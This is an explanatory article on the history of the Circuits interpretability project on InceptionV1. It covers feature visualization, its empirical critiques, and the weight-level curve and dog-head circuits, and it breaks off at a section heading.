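# What the circuits researchers expected of reverse engineering vision models, 2017 to 2021, and what followed

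## The researchers, the network they chose and the programme they set out

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies the internals of trained neural networks to work out how they do what they do. One of its first systematic projects ran from about 2017 to 2021, centred on the online journal Distill and a team at OpenAI. The researchers tried to recover the algorithm run by a single image classifier, InceptionV1, by studying its artificial neurons one at a time and then the numerical weights that connect them. They called a group of connected neurons a "circuit", and the project became known as Circuits. They also thought that the method might work on much larger systems, that different networks would contain the same parts, and that people could audit a network once they understood it, or even learn about the world from it.

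### The parts of an image classifier

Researchers at Google published InceptionV1, an image classifier, in 2014. It takes a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. The labels come from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and around a hundred of the labels are kinds of dog, which is why dogs appear so often in this literature.

Between the picture and the scores lie the neurons, arranged in layers, so that each layer takes its input from the one before. A neuron computes a single number, its activation. It multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the activation is

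max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive, and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights little by little so that the classifier makes fewer mistakes. The designers decide which neurons feed into which, and training normally leaves that unchanged.

Convolution uses the same weights all over the image, since a neuron that responds to a horizontal edge is as useful in the top left corner as in the middle. A convolutional layer slides one small grid of weights, say five by five, across the image and computes an activation at every position. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights rather than a single number, and the positions of the positive weights in the grid show where the earlier neuron has to be active for the later one to respond. The figure of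 about 10,000 neurons for InceptionV1 counts distinct neurons, each with its own weights, regardless of how many positions each one covers. A label such as mixed4c:447 gives the layer (mixed4c, somewhat past the middle) and the neuron's number within it.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the project's series of articles. If a layer has 500 neurons, their activations at one spot in the picture are 500 numbers, which give a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the direction along one axis. The essay's glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which gives one number for each image. The features that matter are directions that respond to a property a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.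 In practice a feature was usually one neuron, though not always, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things.

A circuit is a set of features in the network and the weighted connections between them. If n₁ and n₂ are directions in two neighbouring layers, written as row vectors, and W is the matrix of weights between those layers, the strength of the connection between them is n₁Wn₂ᵀ. For two single neurons, this is the ordinary weight. In an example from *Zoom In*, neurons for windows excite a car detector in mixed4c when they are active towards the top of its receptive field, and neurons for wheels excite it when they are active at the bottom. Most of the circuits the team studied had fewer than a dozen features.

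### Google Brain, Distill and the Clarity team

Chris Olah, the central figure, spent four years at Google Brain, which was then Google's deep learning research group, building tools to visualize what goes on in networks. In March 2017 he and a colleague, Shan Carter, launched the journal Distill with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and others. In the post announcing it, *Distill*, Carter and Olah (2017) complained that explanations and interactive diagrams had no venue and so did not count as real academic contributions. They intended the journal to be that venue.

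*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a larger motive, which was to change the field of machine learning. Researchers earned jobs and tenure by beating the best score on a benchmark, with little regard to why a model worked. Olah wanted the field to put understanding first, as most sciences do, and a recognised journal would let people build careers on such work. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complex circuits.

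At OpenAI, Olah led the interpretability group, called the Clarity team. Its other members in 2020 were Ludwig Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov. According to the credits of *Zoom In*, Olah first tried to explain neurons by their weights in 2018. Goh built on this and found the first recurring pattern, and Cammarata extended the work to much larger and deeper circuits.

*Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 and opened Distill's Circuits thread, an experiment in publishing. Normal papers in the field were too big for the subject, so the editors invited short articles on single circuits or small families of features, interspersed with criticism from experts in neighbouring fields. They ran the thread through an open chat channel. Within months the channel had more than 300 members, though Olah counted only about 20 as active and about ten as researchers working on circuits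 projects. The thread's page eventually listed nine articles.

The group then broke up. Olah left OpenAI in December 2020, with some colleagues, for what became Anthropic, according to a 2021 interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. The new company applied the method to language models, and most of the later evidence comes from that work.

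Distill's editors also announced a one-year pause on 2 July 2021, which they might extend indefinitely. Distill (2021) gave reasons to do with running a journal. The editors were volunteers, had sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a single submission, and were burnt out. They had also lost faith in the journal's founding idea. They now thought that open-minded institutions took good unconventional work seriously wherever it appeared, that conservative ones did not change their position, and that the main shortage was of people with both scientific and design skills. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the circuits research had disappointed anyone, and existing threads could go on publishing. But the project had now lost both its leader and the journal that published its work, which is relevant to why some of its goals went no further.

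### Neurons first, then the weights between them

Olah gave the plainest statement of the programme in a talk at CVPR 2020, a large computer vision conference. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, asked the audience to imagine a program in which every variable has a sensible name (is_line, is_dog, is_car) and every definition is missing. The neurons are the variables and the weights are the code. Someone who does not know what the variables hold cannot make sense of the code, so the work has to go in order, in two steps that he called "not at all easy":

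1. Correctly understand all the neurons.
2. Understand the weights connecting them.

The order explains why researchers often published pictures of the weights in a network's first layer but almost never of those in deeper layers, a habit Olah found telling. First-layer weights connect directly to the red, green and blue channels of the image, so anyone can see what they do. Deeper weights connect neurons to other neurons, and they can't be interpreted until somebody has worked out what the neurons at both ends represent.

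As Olah said himself, most interpretability research had a different aim. Researchers usually wanted a simple, approximate account of a whole network's behaviour or of one decision, while he wanted something closer to decompiling software. In Hubinger's account of Olah's view, the network would be translated into readable code that was faithful to the original, though it might be as long as the entire Linux kernel. The length did not deter Olah, who thought that anyone willing to put in enough effort, even inspecting every neuron, could produce such code. Hubinger notes that this belief set him apart from many others who worked on AI safety.

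InceptionV1 suited such a plan mainly because of its size. Distill's introduction to the thread describes some 10,000 neurons as a large number, "but still on a scale that a group effort could attack". The network was also fixed and public, so everybody could study exactly the same neurons, which biologists who work on animals cannot do. Olah brought up this advantage in the 80,000 Hours interview, along with Microscope, a website OpenAI put up where anyone could look up the neurons.

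At CVPR Olah also set a challenge: to "fully understand" one neural network. No human being, he said, understood any network that was not trivial, and a demonstration that it could be done, even at immense effort, would change how people talked about the subject. He admitted that he did not quite know how to define success. By the following year he had three candidate definitions, in a text he wrote for a request for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Olah, in *Interpretability*, suggested that one might have fully reverse engineered a network if one could do any of the following:

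- State what every neuron does and prove it by induction, layer by layer: take the account of the previous layer as given, and show that the weights then produce the claimed feature in the next.
- Explain every weight, for instance why those from a wheel detector to a car detector are positive at the bottom of the grid and nowhere else (cars have their wheels at the bottom).
- Write the weights by hand, without consulting the original, and get the same network back.

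The definitions are not equivalent. An explanation of a weight can be constructed after the fact, as Olah more or less conceded when he wrote that a theory should ideally predict weights nobody had yet looked at. Rebuilding a network by hand is a clearer test, because the result either works or it does not. Olah thought the team had roughly met all three standards for one family of circuits, the ones that detect curves.

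In the 2020 talk, the team estimated that it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of about 80 per cent in the early layers. In the 2021 text, Olah wrote that about 30 per cent of the network's neurons had been reverse engineered. That is the same share, so the count seems not to have grown in between. Both figures are rough and rest on the team's own judgement of when it understood a neuron. The early layers, where coverage was best, also hold the simpler features, so the remaining 7,000 neurons were probably harder on average than the 3,000 already done. Olah wrote that enough patient work on features would finish the job if humans can understand every feature in a network, but he acknowledged that this assumption was "doing a lot of work".

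### Three claims, on the model of cell theory

The programme makes sense only if networks are built in a way that rewards it. *Zoom In* sets out what would have to be true, in three claims:

- Features: the basic units of a neural network are features, which correspond to directions and which people can rigorously study and understand.
- Circuits: weights connect features into circuits, and people can rigorously study and understand these too.
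- Universality: analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

Olah and his co-authors took the format from Theodor Schwann, the German physiologist who proposed an early version of cell theory in 1839. Biology textbooks also summarise his theory in three claims: the cell is the unit of structure in living things; it is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism; and cells form freely out of surrounding material, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two, but the third was badly wrong, since cells come from the division of other cells. Schwann's theory still founded a science, and Olah and his colleagues concluded that a strong claim can be worth making even if it may turn out false.

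The comparison with cell theory is a fair defence of speculation, though a little generous, because cell theory is known to have succeeded and sets of three bold claims that led nowhere don't get into textbooks. It does make clear that some of the claims could survive even if others failed.

The three claims were not equally important. If features or circuits in the required sense did not exist, there would be nothing to study. If universality failed, the research could continue, but each network would have to be studied separately. It would then make sense to focus on a handful of models that mattered to society and hope that they stopped changing every year. The researchers did not claim much originality, since others had already suggested versions of the first and third claims. They drew their examples from InceptionV1, so their stated belief that the claims held generally was a prediction.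 Olah already knew of a case that might not fit. At CVPR he listed among the open questions why some models, such as ones that learn to play Atari games, seemed largely not to form features with a recognisable meaning.

### Hopes without dates

These expectations are harder to score than ordinary forecasts. The researchers labelled the three claims "deliberately speculative" and offered them partly as advice on a useful way to look at networks, whether or not they were the whole truth. The 2021 text described full understanding of one network as an "aspirational goal", and a general method for networks of any size was a still more ambitious one. Neither goal came with a year or a probability. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a November 2021 response to the request for proposals, endorsed the goal but judged the work "extremely preliminary", with very few examples of deep understanding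 beyond low-level vision.

Claims about small circuits, though, could be tested. Olah and colleagues wanted interpretability to be a natural science with falsifiable claims, so anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when someone edits its weights. They acknowledged that a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about a model's behaviour, but thought that with enough effort one could build the large statements out of the small ones. This was still a hope, and much of what followed depended on whether it was correct.

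The fullest source on the hopes about safety is Hubinger's post, which is second-hand. It lists four uses for a readable network, in what he says is Olah's order of importance: catching problems before release, designing models deliberately, giving a model feedback on how it reached an answer, and using models as microscopes to study the world. Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, and warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Olah replied under the post that the description was "pretty accurate", but added that many of the ideas came from the people around Distill, not all of whom would share his views on safety and strategy. The post is good evidence of what Olah thought in 2019, before the thread began, but much weaker evidence of what the Clarity team expected.

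A deadline came only in 2025, from Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI with Olah and runs Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that the company's goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. Both forecasts can be checked against a date. Both also concern diagnosis, which requires much less than the complete, weight-by-weight account that Olah had proposed for InceptionV1.

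## Reading single neurons

Olah's plan began with individual neurons. To learn what a neuron represents, researchers can search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate it most, or they can construct an image from scratch that activates it strongly. The Clarity team did both. The second technique, called feature visualization, later drew most of the criticism.

### Building an image for a neuron

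Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, described the version of the technique that the Circuits project relied on. Training a network adjusts the weights and leaves the pictures alone. Feature visualization leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture:

1. Start with an image x of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off A(x), the chosen neuron's activation added up over all positions in the image.
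3. Compute the gradient of A, which gives, for every pixel, how much A would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly.
4. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises A, and go back to step 2.

Without any further constraint, the procedure climbs towards

x* = argmaxₓ A(x),

the image for which A is largest. Unfortunately the result is a sort of optical illusion for networks, full of fine, high-frequency patterns that excite the neuron strongly and never occur in photographs. Olah and his co-authors did not fully understand why these patterns form. Part of the cause seems to be that some layers skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

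Researchers therefore changed the objective. Most of their remedies fit the form

x* = argmaxₓ { Eₜ[A(t(x))] − λR(x) },

where t is a small random transformation of the image, Eₜ is the average over such transformations, R(x) is a penalty on fine detail and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The transformations help because noise that works only when the pixels line up exactly does not survive a nudge. The penalty may, for example, add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, though it then suppresses real edges along with the noise. A third remedy is to let a generative model, trained on photographs, draw the image. This gives the most realistic pictures, but then nobody can be sure which parts come from the network under study and which from the generative model.

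For their own pictures, Olah and his co-authors relied on transformations. They ran 2,560 optimization steps, and at each one they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. They also described the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves (a Fourier basis) instead of pixels, which made the optimization faster and the result cleaner. They were not sure whether the change of basis only sped up the optimization or also led it to different images.

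A single optimized image can still mislead a viewer about what a neuron detects. The image for unit 143 in layer mixed4a showed eyes and downward curves, which might have suggested that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimized several images together, with an extra term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed that the neuron responds to this texture, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For another neuron, the same method produced cats, foxes and cars, an early example of a polysemantic neuron.

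### Photographs, atlases and the Microscope

Dataset examples, the photographs that activate a neuron, show how it behaves on real input and at every level of activation, while an optimized image shows only the extreme. But things occur together in photographs, so the examples may not show which of them the neuron detects. In his CVPR talk, Olah gave the example of neuron 4b:409, whose top photographs all showed dogs' heads. A detector for snouts, or for a kind of fur found only on heads, would have picked out the same photographs. The optimized image contained a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, so the neuron did depend on the whole head.

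Both techniques examine one neuron at a time, though networks rarely use a neuron in isolation. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) set out to show combinations of neurons, which they compared to words made from letters. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded a whole layer's activations at one random position in each, which gave a million vectors of perhaps 512 numbers each. They used the UMAP algorithm to lay the vectors out on a flat map, with similar vectors close together. They then divided the map into cells, averaged the vectors in each cell and made a feature visualization of each average. For these visualizations, they multiplied the usual score by a power of the cosine between the image's activations and the target, so that matching the target's direction counted for more than producing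 a large activation.

The atlas for mixed4c has animal heads in one corner, which shade into fur, then legs, then bare ground, beaches and open water. An atlas can also show which features contribute to a classification. In mixed4d, the cells that favour the label "fireboat" contain windows, cranes and water, and the cells with windows favour "streetcar" even more. But an atlas can only map activations that occur in the sampled photographs, and a smooth path across the flat map need not be smooth in the original 512 dimensions.

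OpenAI put the Microscope online in April 2020, giving researchers a shared reference and a faster way to inspect neurons. It covered every significant layer and neuron of eight vision models (the announcement also gives the number as nine). According to InfoQ (2020), visitors could see feature visualizations, the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly, and plots of how it responded to families of synthetic images. Computing all this takes hundreds of hours on graphics processors, which many researchers could not afford. Each neuron had its own link, so a sceptic could look up the car detector, and the wheel and window detectors that feed into it, in seconds.

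### Seven arguments for curve detectors

Many researchers doubted that neurons had meanings at all, and suspected that earlier reports had mistaken a correlation for one. The Clarity team chose to argue the point on a family of ten neurons in layer mixed3b that seemed to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in its own orientation. Everybody accepted edge detectors and many doubted detectors for ears or faces, so curves were a modest step beyond common ground. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments, none of which applies only to curves:

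1. Feature visualization reliably produces curves. The optimization adds something to the image only if it raises the activation, so this counts against the possibility that the neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs, such as the face of a clock.
2. The photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately contain flatter or slightly rotated ones. This counts against a neuron that behaves one way on an extreme synthetic image and another way on ordinary pictures.
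3. The neurons respond as expected to drawn curves of varying orientation, curvature and background, and do not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. That excludes a general detector of lines or corners, and one that depends on a particular background.
4. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, its activation faded and the next neuron in the family took over, until the family had covered the full circle. The ten neurons therefore detect rotated versions of one thing, which would be an odd coincidence if each had a different meaning.
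5. The weights leading into the neurons spell out a method for detecting curves, with no sign of a second cause of activation, though the team did not understand many of the smaller weights.
6. The neurons in the next layer that use the curve detectors detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals, which counts against a hidden second function.
7. Weights that the team set by hand, following its account of the method, gave neurons that behaved much like the originals, so the account cannot have left out anything essential.

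Olah and colleagues conceded that they could still have missed a rare second stimulus. Cammarata looked for one by sorting more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated neuron 3b:379. His labels matched the strong activations well. But weak activations are far more common, and many of the patches that caused them seemed to contain no curve. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the sample when each level of activation was weighted by its contribution to the neuron's average output. The team attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors. When it visualized what had excited the neuron in the doubtful patches, it found that many contained faint curves Cammarata had missed. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the team's own tools to correct the human labels that were supposed to check those tools.

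Tiny changes in the orientation or curvature of the drawn curves, barely visible to a person, sometimes changed a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. So "detects curves" is a good general description of these neurons, but it doesn't reliably predict their exact activations.

### How far the reading got

The team had expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. Nobody could study 10,000 neurons at that rate, so most of them got much less attention.

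The broadest published result was a taxonomy of the first five layers, which hold 1,056 neurons. It grew out of Olah's resolve to spend at least a little time on every neuron in the network. The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle. The third layer has detectors for lines, corners and very small curves. By the fifth layer the network has boundary detectors, which combine several cues, including the contrast that high-low frequency detectors pick up. Many other units in the fifth layer are too specialised to describe simply by shape or texture but not yet specific to any object. Olah described the families of neurons as ad hoc. He suspected that some were real divisions and regarded others as categories of convenience. Some neurons later got whole articles, while many had only a few minutes of attention.

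These five layers contain only some of the 3,000 neurons that the team counted as understood in 2020. If the 80 per cent coverage of early vision refers to these layers, they contain about 850 of the 3,000. The other 2,150 or so are among nearly 9,000 neurons in later layers, so the team counted about a quarter of those later neurons as understood. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as understanding. For a neuron that somebody looked at for five minutes, much of the evidence must have been a visualization and a page of photographs, and several groups soon tested how reliable each of these is.

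### Testing the pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a neuron will do. They used InceptionV1 and the 2017 visualization method. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that excited a neuron strongly and nine that excited it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it. The example images were sometimes visualizations and sometimes photographs.

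In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time after seeing visualizations and 92 per cent after seeing photographs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and people who saw no examples did little better. Correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the figures were 72 per cent for visualizations and 91 per cent for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Neurons that Olah and his co-authors had picked out as especially readable were only slightly easier than random ones, so hand-picking probably had not made the method look much better than it was.

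The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline, and were surprised that participants did better with them. The result contradicts the idea that an optimized image conveys more precisely what a neuron responds to because it need not look like a photograph, at least for predicting the neuron's response to photographs. But the 82 per cent score with optimized images is still far above chance, on neurons from all over the network. The test was easy because the two photographs participants chose between came from opposite extremes of the neuron's range. It also could not detect the error that optimization is supposed to prevent. A participant who mistook a dog-head detector for a snout detector would still have chosen the correct photograph.

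Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, went further and built networks with misleading visualizations. They took two units in the last layer of InceptionV1, one that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from images produced during optimization with 99.49 per cent accuracy. A few extra units then passed on the feather signal for photographs and the doughnut signal for everything else. The combined unit classified feathers normally, but its feature visualization showed a doughnut. A variant of the method produced visualizations of the Mona Lisa. When the researchers scrambled the visualizations of the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a second network, ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same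 picture with no loss of accuracy.

This took deliberate sabotage, so it matters to an auditor who does not trust the developer, but much less to a team studying a public network. The group's next experiment used an ordinary InceptionV1. If a visualization of "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in each layer as photographs of cats do. The researchers measured this similarity on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes the synthetic image differently from photographs of cats before classifying both as "cat". The experiment covered only units for whole classes, at the end of the network, so it provides little evidence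 about the curve detectors, which are only a few layers from the input. But it gives serious reason to doubt visualizations of the later neurons, which the circuits team covered less thoroughly and where there are more layers in which the processing of a visualization can differ from that of a photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well the images that maximize and minimize a unit's activation f can predict its response to other images. Someone who knows both images and their activations exactly can guess halfway between the two values and never be off by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. For neural networks in general, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another function that has the same extremes but behaves differently on other images. Even knowing that f is convex does not help enough. This is a worst-case result,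 and the people in Borowski's experiment did much better than chance, which suggests that trained neurons are considerably more regular than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues' practical advice, which Olah's group could mostly accept, was to use visualizations to explore and form hypotheses, confirm the hypotheses by other means, and always look at photographs too.

Photographs have an equivalent problem, which researchers found while studying text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google, by the usual method of collecting the sentences that activate a neuron most. The sentences often had an obvious theme, but sentences collected for the same neuron from another body of text often had a different and equally obvious one. A neuron that seemed to encode one simple concept, judging from a single body of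 text, could encode something far more complex. The same happened with combinations of neurons, so the problem was not limited to studying neurons singly. The researchers traced it partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one body of text.

The dataset examples for InceptionV1 came from ImageNet, which also covers only a narrow range of possible pictures. The team addressed this for the curve detectors by drawing its own curves, which it could vary at will. Such test images are harder to make for a neuron that seems to detect dogs' heads, although Olah and colleagues suggested rendering heads from a 3D model.

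The team defended its pictures of neurons as names. At CVPR Olah called them "variable names", since a small picture is easier to remember than a label like 4b:409 and conveys more. A programmer who calls a variable is_dog does not claim to have described everything the variable does. This answers Geirhos's theorem, which concerns what a picture can guarantee by itself, and the 2017 article had already warned that feature visualization alone would never give a satisfactory understanding. The defence is less convincing as an account of how the team worked, because the team also treated pictures as evidence. Olah and colleagues wrote that a visualization together with dataset examples was "already quite a strong argument" about what a neuron detects. Five further arguments supported the name for the curve detectors, but most neurons had fewer, and a misleading name can go unnoticed and distort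 the reading of every circuit that contains the neuron.

### The same method on text

Feature visualization depends on being able to change the input by small amounts, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so its input can't change gradually from "dog" to "cat". However, the model converts each token into a list of numbers, which can change smoothly. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) optimized these numbers instead. But the optimized list may not correspond to any token, and replacing it with the nearest real token may cause the activation to collapse.

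Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, kept to real tokens and used the gradient only as a hint. Their method starts with eight random prompts of twelve tokens. In each round it uses the gradient to shortlist 512 promising replacements at every position, makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping a single token, and keeps the best, for 300 rounds. Since the prompts that excite a neuron most are gibberish, the text equivalent of high-frequency noise, the score includes a penalty:

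L(t) = f(t) − λH(t).

Here f(t) is the neuron's activation on prompt t, and H(t) measures how improbable the prompt is, token by token, under a language model. Each of the eight prompts has its own λ, so the researcher can choose afterwards from prompts that range from more fluent to better at activating the neuron.

On Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, they found a neuron that responds to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It responds even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example", which a search through ordinary text would be unlikely to find. Their own search gave inconsistent results, with sixty runs from different starting points reaching maximum activations between 2.4 and 10.2. The neuron was specific to these phrases only at activations above about 5. Below that, many other prompts activated it too.

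Most work on language models still uses top-activating examples from a dataset, the method whose pitfalls Bolukbasi and colleagues demonstrated. Progress has been slow on the alternative, which is to search for text that activates a chosen part of the model. *ContextBench* (2025) set up a standard test for such methods because some existing ones produced fluent text but could not target an internal activation, while others produced the activation with text that no person would write. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, still described feature visualization for language models as underexplored and prone to getting stuck on mediocre prompts. Their method did better than earlier ones across layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They applied it to directions extracted by a sparse autoencoder, not to single neurons, and judged the prompts against how strongly ordinary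 text activates the same directions. A prompt can score well on such a measure and still mislead readers about what the direction represents. Only an experiment with people, like the one Borowski and colleagues ran for images, would show how often that happens.

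## Reading an algorithm from the weights

Once researchers have named a neuron, even provisionally, they can start to interpret the weights that lead into it. This second step of Olah's programme was more unusual than the first. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Visualizing Weights* that, as far as they knew, nobody outside the circuits project had matched weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

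### From numbers to a readable grid

The weights from one neuron to another might form a five-by-five grid, with the positive ones along an arc. If the earlier neuron detects short curves, the later one probably detects a longer curve. If the earlier neuron detects fur, the same weights detect a curved strip of fur. The grid alone does not distinguish these cases, so the team drew each grid next to small pictures of the two neurons it connects, usually their feature visualizations.

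A neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 has hundreds of inputs, each with its own grid of weights, and the team mostly looked at the inputs with the largest weights. It could also summarize all the inputs with non-negative matrix factorization, a standard technique that reduces them to a few weighted groups. For six high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, two groups explained most of the weights, one made up of neurons for fine detail and the other of neurons for smoothness. The six detectors combined these groups in different spatial patterns.

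The connection a researcher wants to see may also be spread across more than one set of weights. To save computation, InceptionV1 often splits a large convolution into two steps. A 1x1 convolution first combines all the neurons at each position into far fewer channels, called a bottleneck, and a 5x5 convolution then takes only those channels as input. Because so much information passes through so few channels, the bottleneck units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name.

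The team's solution was to multiply the two steps together. Let aᵢ(p) be the activation of earlier neuron i at position p. The bottleneck unit k computes

bₖ(p) = max(0, Σᵢ uₖᵢaᵢ(p) + cₖ),

and the later neuron adds up vₖ(p)bₖ(p) over all the bottleneck units and all 25 positions. Without the "max(0, …)" in the middle, the two steps collapse into one, with a single weight from neuron i at each position:

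wᵢ(p) = Σₖ vₖ(p)uₖᵢ.

The team's diagrams show these 25 numbers as a grid. They describe the connection exactly only while the bottleneck units are above zero, because the calculation ignores one ReLU. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this simplification in *Zoom In*.

Voss and colleagues called the results "expanded weights". They also calculated them across several layers, by replacing every non-linear operation in the model with the closest linear one and then taking gradients through it. This sometimes reveals a simpler structure. For example, neuron 208 in mixed3b takes its strongest input from five neurons that distinguish black and white from colour, but those connections alone don't make its function clear. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that the five neurons together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

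For some neurons, expanded weights hide the effect of earlier neurons because they leave out the ReLUs in between. Boundary detectors, for example, respond when fine detail meets smooth texture, whichever is on the left. In simplified form, let h measure how much more detail there is on the left than on the right. One high-low frequency detector computes max(0, h), its mirror image computes max(0, −h), and the boundary detector adds them to get |h|, the size of the difference. Without the two ReLUs, the sum becomes h − h, which is always zero. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in neuron 345 of mixed3b, which appeared to be unaffected by neurons two layers back that in fact affect it strongly. They suggested computing the gradient for particular images instead, or finding the largest gradient that any image can produce.

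### The curve circuit

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. When an early detector and a later one have similar orientations, the weights between them are positive along an arc shaped like the later detector's curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. So the later detector is excited when short curves in roughly the right direction appear at each point along a longer one. When the orientations are opposed, the weights along the arc are negative, so the early detector inhibits the later one.

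An example with invented numbers shows how this selects curves. A later neuron receives input from three positions along an arc. At each position, the weight is 0.5 for an early detector with the matching orientation and −0.5 for one with the opposing orientation. The constant, or bias, is −1. Each early detector has an activation of 1 if it detects its curve and 0 otherwise.

| Image | Sum before ReLU | Activation |
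|---|---|---|
| Curve that matches at all three positions | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Straight line that touches the arc at one position | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0 |
| S-shape that matches at two positions and bends the other way at the third | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Curve in the opposing orientation at all three positions | −0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −2.5 | 0 |

Because of the bias, the neuron fires only when several positions provide evidence of a curve, and the negative weights lower its activation when there is evidence against one. Real detectors are less selective and respond weakly to straight edges at certain angles. They are still inactive most of the time. For neuron 3b:379, the sum before ReLU averages about −200 over the dataset and is positive in only about 11 per cent of cases.

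The team's tests with drawn angles fit this mechanism. A curve detector responded somewhat when either side of an angle lined up with a tangent to its preferred curve, and most strongly when both sides did. The early curve detectors also mistakenly respond, though weakly, to a curve turned by 180 degrees from the preferred one, while the later detectors in mixed3b do not. Inhibition from opposing orientations is a natural explanation for this difference.

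If the later detector's orientation changes, the arc of weights rotates with it. Olah and colleagues called this an equivariant circuit. It greatly reduces the work, because anyone who understands one detector in the family more or less understands the rest. The families that feed into the curve detectors, from Gabor filters through rough line detectors to lines and early curves, have the same symmetry. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarized the articles in his Alignment Newsletter, estimated that it reduces the work by a factor of about 50. He also wondered whether this kind of symmetry would exist in language or was peculiar to vision. Without it, the method might take too much work to use elsewhere.

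The team could not explain why curve detectors in many models also respond slightly to short lines that stick out at right angles from the curve, like the teeth of a comb. They considered several explanations, including wheel spokes, fur detection, and a side effect of how the circuit uses inhibition, but none was clearly better than the others.

### Dogs facing left and right

Olah and colleagues also described a circuit for detecting dogs' heads, which covers four layers, to show that the weights of later layers are readable. The curve circuit had left room for doubt about this because curves need only simple parts.

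InceptionV1 recognizes a dog's head whether the snout points left or right. It does this with two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for each direction, although it would be easier to look for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. At each step the two pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast. In the fourth layer, neurons that take input from both pathways respond to a head facing either way. The researchers called this pattern "unioning over cases" and admitted some surprise that training could produce it.

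The grids add detail about position. Some neurons in the pathways detect a head together with a neck, and they respond to the head only on the correct side. At the final step, the regions of positive weight extend from the centre in different directions for the two orientations, so the snouts end up at the same point.

The researchers tested this account by editing the network. According to Olah's CVPR slides, when the team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. Deleting almost any useful neuron causes mistakes, but the proposed circuit predicts mistakes on right-facing animals in particular, which makes this result stronger evidence. Olah and colleagues had noted in a footnote that eyes, fur and other parts also influence the later head detectors directly, bypassing both pathways. The result suggests that these direct connections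 weren't enough to recognize the animals, since the deletion should otherwise have done little harm.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

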